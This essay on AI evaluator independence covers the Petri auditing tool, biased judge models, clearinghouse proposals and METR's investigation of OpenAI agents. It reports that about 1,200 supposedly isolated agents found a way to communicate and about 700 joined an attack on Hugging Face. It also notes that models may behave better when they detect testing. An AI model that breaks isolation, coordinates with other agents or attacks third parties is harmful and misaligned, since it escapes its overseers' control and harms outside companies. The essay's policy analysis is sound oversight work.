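The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a pre-release version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, AISI later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The tool has since grown, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scales for the judge.

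Models can often tell when Petri is testing them and may then behave better than usual, a weakness that a change of owner cannot fix. Dish, an add-on in the latest version, makes scenarios more realistic by using the instructions and software that surround the model in real products.

### What Anthropic handed over

Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026, saying the move would help keep the tool independent of any AI lab. It compared the transfer to its donation of MCP to the Linux Foundation. It also said Petri would join two other tools at Meridian: Inspect, the evaluation software that Petri runs on, and Scout, which analyses transcripts.

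Control of Inspect and Petri is divided between AISI and Meridian. AISI released Inspect as open source in May 2024, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* lists a UK government account as the owner of the tool's code repository. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is a founder at Meridian. Petri's releases come from Meridian's repository, and AISI's Red Team also works on Petri.

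This split is probably good for independence. Meridian couldn't change the official copy of Inspect without the UK government's consent, and the government has its own staff who understand Petri. But the arrangement depends heavily on a few people. Allaire's account on PyPI, the site developers install Python software from, lists Inspect, Scout, Dish and another Petri add-on. Others may have the same publishing rights, but an organisation that relies on these tools should check whether they do.

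Petri uses the MIT licence, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*, and so does Inspect. This licence is permissive, so outsiders can fork both tools, but Meridian could also make later versions of Petri closed source.

Meridian's chief executive, Charles Teague, is publicly identified, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor the introduction to Petri's documentation names Meridian's board or funders, or explains who decides what Petri should test. A regulator should find this out before it recommends the tool, above all whether any AI developer pays Meridian or can appoint a board member. Epoch AI's *Our funding* is a useful model for disclosure because it lists every donation of $70,000 or more that this research group has received, with the date and often the purpose.

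### What developers still control

The handover removed Anthropic's formal control over Petri. This is valuable because a rival can now contribute to Petri, or publish a bad result for Claude, without dealing with Anthropic. But an audit still needs several things that AI developers supply.

| What an audit needs | Who supplies it | How the supplier could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor and judge models | Any developer the user chooses | Update or withdraw a model, which changes later scores |
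| Scenarios | Anthropic at first, now Meridian, AISI and users | Leave out situations where some models do badly |
| Access to the target | The target's developer | Refuse or delay access before release |
| Computing time | The evaluator, or the developer through free credits | Limit how much testing the evaluator can do |
| Permission to publish | Nobody for models on sale, often the developer for unreleased ones | Remove findings or hold up the report |

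Users can pick any auditor and judge, but many will copy the example in the instructions. In Anthropic's original guide, *Core Concepts*, Claude models served as the auditor, the judge and the model being tested. Meridian's current example uses one Claude model to audit an OpenAI model and another to judge it, so users who copy it have Anthropic's models test and grade a competitor's.

This doesn't mean the scores are unfair, since Claude may be an excellent judge. But a judge could favour answers that resemble its own, or share its developer's views about good behaviour. A better score for its own developer's model isn't enough to prove bias, because that model may really behave better. To tell the difference, evaluators can give the same transcripts to judges from two developers, and to people who don't know which model wrote what. Suppose they get these average scores, where higher is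 worse:

| Scored by | Developer A's model | Developer B's model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's judge | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B's judge | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| People | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The human raters and both judges all scored A's model as better behaved. Compared with the human scores, A's judge overstates the lead by 0.6 points and B's judge understates it by 0.2, so each judge favours its own developer, A's more strongly. Without the human scores, the evaluators would know that the judges differed by 0.8 points, but not which judge was responsible.

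The auditor needs a similar check, because it might press a competitor's model harder. That check costs more, since each new auditor has to hold new conversations. A full run of Petri's built-in scenarios can take up to 5,100 turns (170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each), and Meridian warns that this takes hours and costs a significant amount. Meridian could reasonably run both checks once for each major version and publish the results, so that users don't have to. It could also change its example to use a judge made by neither Anthropic nor the target's developer.

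The choice of scenarios can matter more than the judge. Suppose model A behaves badly in 10% of the scenarios about flattery and 30% of those about sabotage, and model B does the reverse. If 80% of the scenarios are about flattery, A fails 14% overall and B fails 26%. If 80% are about sabotage, the figures swap. Whoever chooses the mix can therefore decide which model looks safer, even if every scenario is fair. A tool like Petri should report each kind of behaviour separately, and outsiders should have a say in any overall score.

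Petri's users also need developers to promise not to close testers' accounts. Meridian warns that developers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and auditing for harmful behaviour involves sending many such requests.

### The investigation that ran on OpenAI's credits

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, tries not to depend on developers for money. According to METR, it is funded mainly by donations, can't accept any from employees of leading AI companies, and has never taken funding from those companies. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. An investigation in the summer of 2026 is a good test of how independent this arrangement makes it.

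In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation could cover. Its own inquiry and its plans to prevent another attack were out of scope.
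- Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.
- OpenAI paid METR nothing, but provided about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models.
- METR could publish the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the public report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

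OpenAI was also generous in some ways. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and it gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. A company that wanted a whitewash would probably not have done this. The terms were also better than those for METR's earlier report on GPT-5. METR disclosed at the time that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the whole text of that report.

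In a footnote to the report, METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this. The admission is good evidence that refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent, because an evaluator that needs an invitation still has a reason to keep the developer happy.

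The free credits caused a less obvious problem. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. Such a model might overlook or excuse behaviour it would show itself. METR could have checked a sample with another company's model, but OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted its confidential transcripts on a competitor's servers. An open-weight model, which evaluators can run on their own computers, would avoid both problems.

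A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, and suggested making this compulsory for serious incidents. That seems right for incidents that harm other companies, because Hugging Face and its users had an interest in the findings but no say over what METR could examine.

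### What evaluators and labs want

By September 2026, several leading AI companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside them. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, Meridian's Charles Teague. METR and OpenAI fell short of the letter's conditions. They broke no promise by doing so, since the letter appeared three weeks after METR's report, but the comparison is useful.

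| What the letter asks for | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the company | No payment, but about $400,000 in free credits |
| Several evaluation organisations with different expertise | METR and one researcher from Redwood |
| Publication, with temporary redactions for a few specified reasons | OpenAI could remove nearly anything that wasn't public |
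| The same access as senior staff who do similar work | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Independent donors, but no guarantee of future access |

These conditions are sensible, but the first leaves a large gap. It lets a developer pay an evaluator a fixed fee year after year, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer knows it could lose that income after a harsh report, even if no written condition says so. A limit on the share of income from any one developer would help. The letter calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but doesn't specify who would provide it.

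Some of the pressure on evaluators comes from personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators in the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a fair answer for this investigation, but someone else should lead the next one at OpenAI. METR had also just hired a researcher from Anthropic.

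AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, so it makes more sense to bar these people temporarily from testing a former employer's models than to exclude them altogether. A former Anthropic employee could test Google's models straight away and Anthropic's after, say, three years. This wouldn't remove a general sympathy for AI companies, so the team should also include people who have never worked for one.

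Commercial firms can also serve as evaluators. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing tests focus on performance and neglect things like how often a model creates security flaws in software. Firms like Booz Allen depend less on AI developers than specialist evaluators do, because they have many other customers. But the letter would rule out any firm that also sells a lot of other services to the developer it tests, or buys that developer's models at a special price.

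Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Competitors would have the expertise and a strong incentive to look for flaws. But each lab would know that the others would soon review its own models, so they might all go easy on a problem they share. Labs would also be reluctant to show rivals their unreleased work.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the evaluators

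The Federation of American Scientists wants to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. In September 2026 it proposed that the US government create a clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between them. The clearinghouse would accredit and supervise evaluators, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an evaluator to each audit. The proposal compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

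The best part of the idea is having the clearinghouse assign audits. Suppose there are ten accredited evaluators. If developers choose among them, the most lenient one may win most of the work, which gives the others a reason to be lenient too. If the clearinghouse assigns audits at random, each evaluator has a one in ten chance of getting the next audit, however harsh its last report was.

The opt-in fees weaken this protection. If four developers each pay $5 million a year and one leaves after a bad report, the clearinghouse loses a quarter of its budget. All the evaluators would therefore have a reason to keep developers in the scheme, even though no single evaluator would gain from leniency towards one developer. The clearinghouse could ask for three years' fees in advance. Better still, governments could buy AI only from developers that take part, which would make leaving expensive.

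Twenty investigations like METR's would use about $8 million in credits a year at the same rate, excluding salaries. That is a lot for this field. The AI Safety Fund, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations, had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But developers spend far more than $8 million on their models, and they could supply the credits themselves.

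The EU's code of practice already asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). The clearinghouse should receive and distribute the credits so that a developer can't give more to evaluators it likes. It would also have to check that developers treat evaluators' accounts the same as ordinary customers' accounts.

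A small part of the money should go to shared tools. Inspect Evals is a free collection of more than 200 tests that run on Inspect. Its users include AISI, METR and the US government's AI testing centre, but in *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact had to ask donors for $50,000 to keep the collection going. OpenAI gave METR eight times that amount in credits for one investigation. A project so short of money would find it hard to turn down a developer's offer to take it over.

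Evaluators have found reasonable ways to protect unreleased models, which developers may object to showing to outsiders. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. The clearinghouse should require measures like these for accreditation, because one leak from a careless evaluator could make developers leave the scheme.

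Confidentiality can also hide embarrassing findings. The clearinghouse should decide disputes about redactions after hearing from both the evaluator and the developer. It could let a developer hide a technique that competitors would copy, but not the fact that its safeguards had failed. Each redaction should have an end date.

**Expertise.** A clearinghouse needs capable evaluators to assign, but few organisations can investigate 70,000 messages between AI agents. Strict accreditation could worsen the shortage, and it might favour large audit firms that are good at paperwork over small groups that understand the models. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm. Accrediting evaluators by subject would help, because a group with biologists could then test for biological risks without knowing how to examine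 a recruitment tool.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a fund instead. To qualify, assessors would have to show strong internal security and a record of testing AI models for weaknesses. They would use approved methods, which could change over time. Industry, academics and nonprofits would help develop the requirements. A fund would be quicker to set up than a federal body. But developers could use their role to write requirements that exclude a harsh evaluator, so vendors should be limited to one third of the votes here too.

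The clearinghouse seems a better long-term arrangement than the current mix of invitations and donations, but it would need to change so that developers can't leave easily and it pays for training new evaluators from the start. Even then, somebody has to supervise the clearinghouse, and the proposal gives that job to the government.

### Letting the government do it

A government can fund tests without developers' money and pass laws that give its evaluators access. But it can also be secretive, and may want its own country's AI companies to succeed. American policy in 2026 shows both problems.

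On 2 June, an executive order called for a framework for testing whether advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed it by the August deadline and that developers can choose whether to take part. But the White House hadn't released the framework document, its measures or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

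In September this secrecy led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued* (Hale, 2026) reports the allegation that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI. The allegation is unproven, but secrecy makes it hard to refute. If a company close to the government passed the tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether it passed because its model was safe or because the government had done it a favour.

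Some secrecy is justified, especially for hacking tests, whose details could help criminals. But a government can publish the rules of a test without publishing the questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a separate voluntary programme in July 2026 that does roughly this. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes how the agency tests models on data their developers haven't seen, and names the first three subjects: quantum science, genomics and public safety. These image-analysis tasks are much less sensitive than hacking, but the same approach would work for the White House's framework. The government could publish who takes part, what counts as a failure and what happens afterwards, while keeping the tests secret.

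The White House doesn't seem eager to take full control of testing. An official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted. If the companies decide what the government tests, public control adds little independence. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that federal agencies can handle evaluation alone, because recent Supreme Court decisions have left the agencies more exposed to party politics. That is partly why it wants private evaluators under public supervision.

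By November there was also a White House accord on AI, and people in the audit business were asking who would check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a giant loophole. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argued that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The danger they describe is real, though both have a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms.

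Other governments and US states are building separate schemes. California's legislature passed a bill in August 2026 that would require a state agency to certify independent organisations for testing advanced models by January 2028. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June to advise on the AI Act. AISI has published its evaluation software, Inspect, and a guide to the computing systems around it, so other evaluators don't have to build their own. Apollo Research, a safety lab, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial.

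Having several evaluation schemes makes capture harder, because a developer that persuades one government to weaken its tests still faces the others' tests. It will also duplicate some work, and developers will complain about repeating similar tests. The schemes would need to publish enough about their methods for outsiders to notice when one gives much better scores than the rest. They should also avoid relying on the same judge model, since a bias in that model would affect all their results.
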